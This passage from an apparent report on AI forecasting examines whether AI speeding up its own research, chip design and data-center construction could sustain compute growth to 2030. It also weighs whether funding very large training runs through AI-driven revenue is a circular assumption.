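| 3x | The figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 15 percent |
| 10x | A 2026 estimate that includes post-training | 7 percent |

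The reported 9 percent would already be enough at 10x per year, but only a third of what is needed at 1.9x. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. With chips and human researchers held fixed, AI progress sustained itself in 49 percent of the simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

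The feedback loop has probably strengthened in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. METR's finding of a doubled pace came after Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15x to 1.3x.

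Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company's progress already meets this definition. She also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

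The main uncertainty is whether AI's feedback into its own development will compound. AI helps most with research whose results a computer can check, and some of these tasks have a ceiling. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth that fade when the remaining work becomes the bottleneck.

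AI could offset a compute slowdown by speeding up research, though, even if that feedback didn't sustain itself indefinitely. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that each year brought two years' worth of gains (9x instead of 3x), effective compute would grow almost 12x per year even with training compute growing only 1.3x. That is close to the 15x in the first row of the earlier table. Todd argues that progress will slow around 2030 unless AI can speed up research by then, and AI may already be doing so to some extent.

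### AI that speeds up chips and construction

Better chip design could keep compute growing after spending levels off. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that hardware improvements have raised computing power per dollar about 1.5x per year. If AI doubled that pace, fitting two years of improvement into one, the computing power of the chips sold each year would grow 2.25x per year with no increase in spending, compared with about 2.5x per year since 2024.

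For AI to speed up compute growth by designing better chips, design would have to be the main constraint. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that improved circuits in production chips, so AI already helps with part of the work. But better-designed chips still need memory, packaging and a factory to make them, and chipmakers wait more than a year for new factory equipment. AI would have to speed up those steps too, or find designs that get much more computing power from existing factories.

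There is much less evidence that AI speeds up construction. It could help engineers plan sites and prepare permit applications, but it can't settle disputes with neighbors. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Of the three routes, faster construction is the least likely to affect training runs before 2030, because most of the equipment for those runs will come from factories and power projects already under way.

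### Is the argument circular?

Forecasts that rely on these feedbacks can be circular. If only an economy already transformed by AI could pay for the training run that a transformative system requires, a forecaster who expects growth from AI to fund that run has assumed the transformation they are trying to predict.

Whether this is a real problem depends on the size of the run. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49x per year from Grok 4's level, larger runs at the start of 2030 would cost roughly:

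| Training run | Cost | Share of current world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2e29 FLOP | $33 billion | 0.03 percent |
| 1e30 FLOP | $160 billion | 0.1 percent |
| 1e31 FLOP | $1.6 trillion | 1.4 percent |
| 1e32 FLOP | $16 trillion | 14 percent |

A run of 2e29 FLOP would cost less than OpenAI is spending on compute this year, so expecting someone to pay for it isn't circular. A run of 1e30 would cost less than Amazon's capital expenditure in 2026. The circularity objection starts to matter around 1e31 FLOP, especially since a lab would also have to pay for experiments, and it is very strong at 1e32.

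The usual reply is that partial automation might be enough. AI that did a few percent of the world's paid work could earn several trillion dollars a year, which would pay for a 1e31 FLOP training run even if most of the economy stayed the same. AI that did part of the research would also lower the cost of the run. If it raised algorithmic progress from 3x per year to 9x, the compute requirement would fall tenfold in about one year instead of two. Each generation of models would then only need to earn enough to fund the next, and only the last would need to be transformative.

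This answers the logical objection but leaves an empirical one, which is that each generation has to earn enough, or impress investors enough, in time to fund the next. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will first accelerate in narrow areas such as software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while its broader economic value grows more slowly. That would lower the compute requirement without bringing in the trillions of dollars that a very large run would cost. Partial automation could be enough if better algorithms cut the requirement to about 1e30 FLOP, but not if it stays near 1e32.
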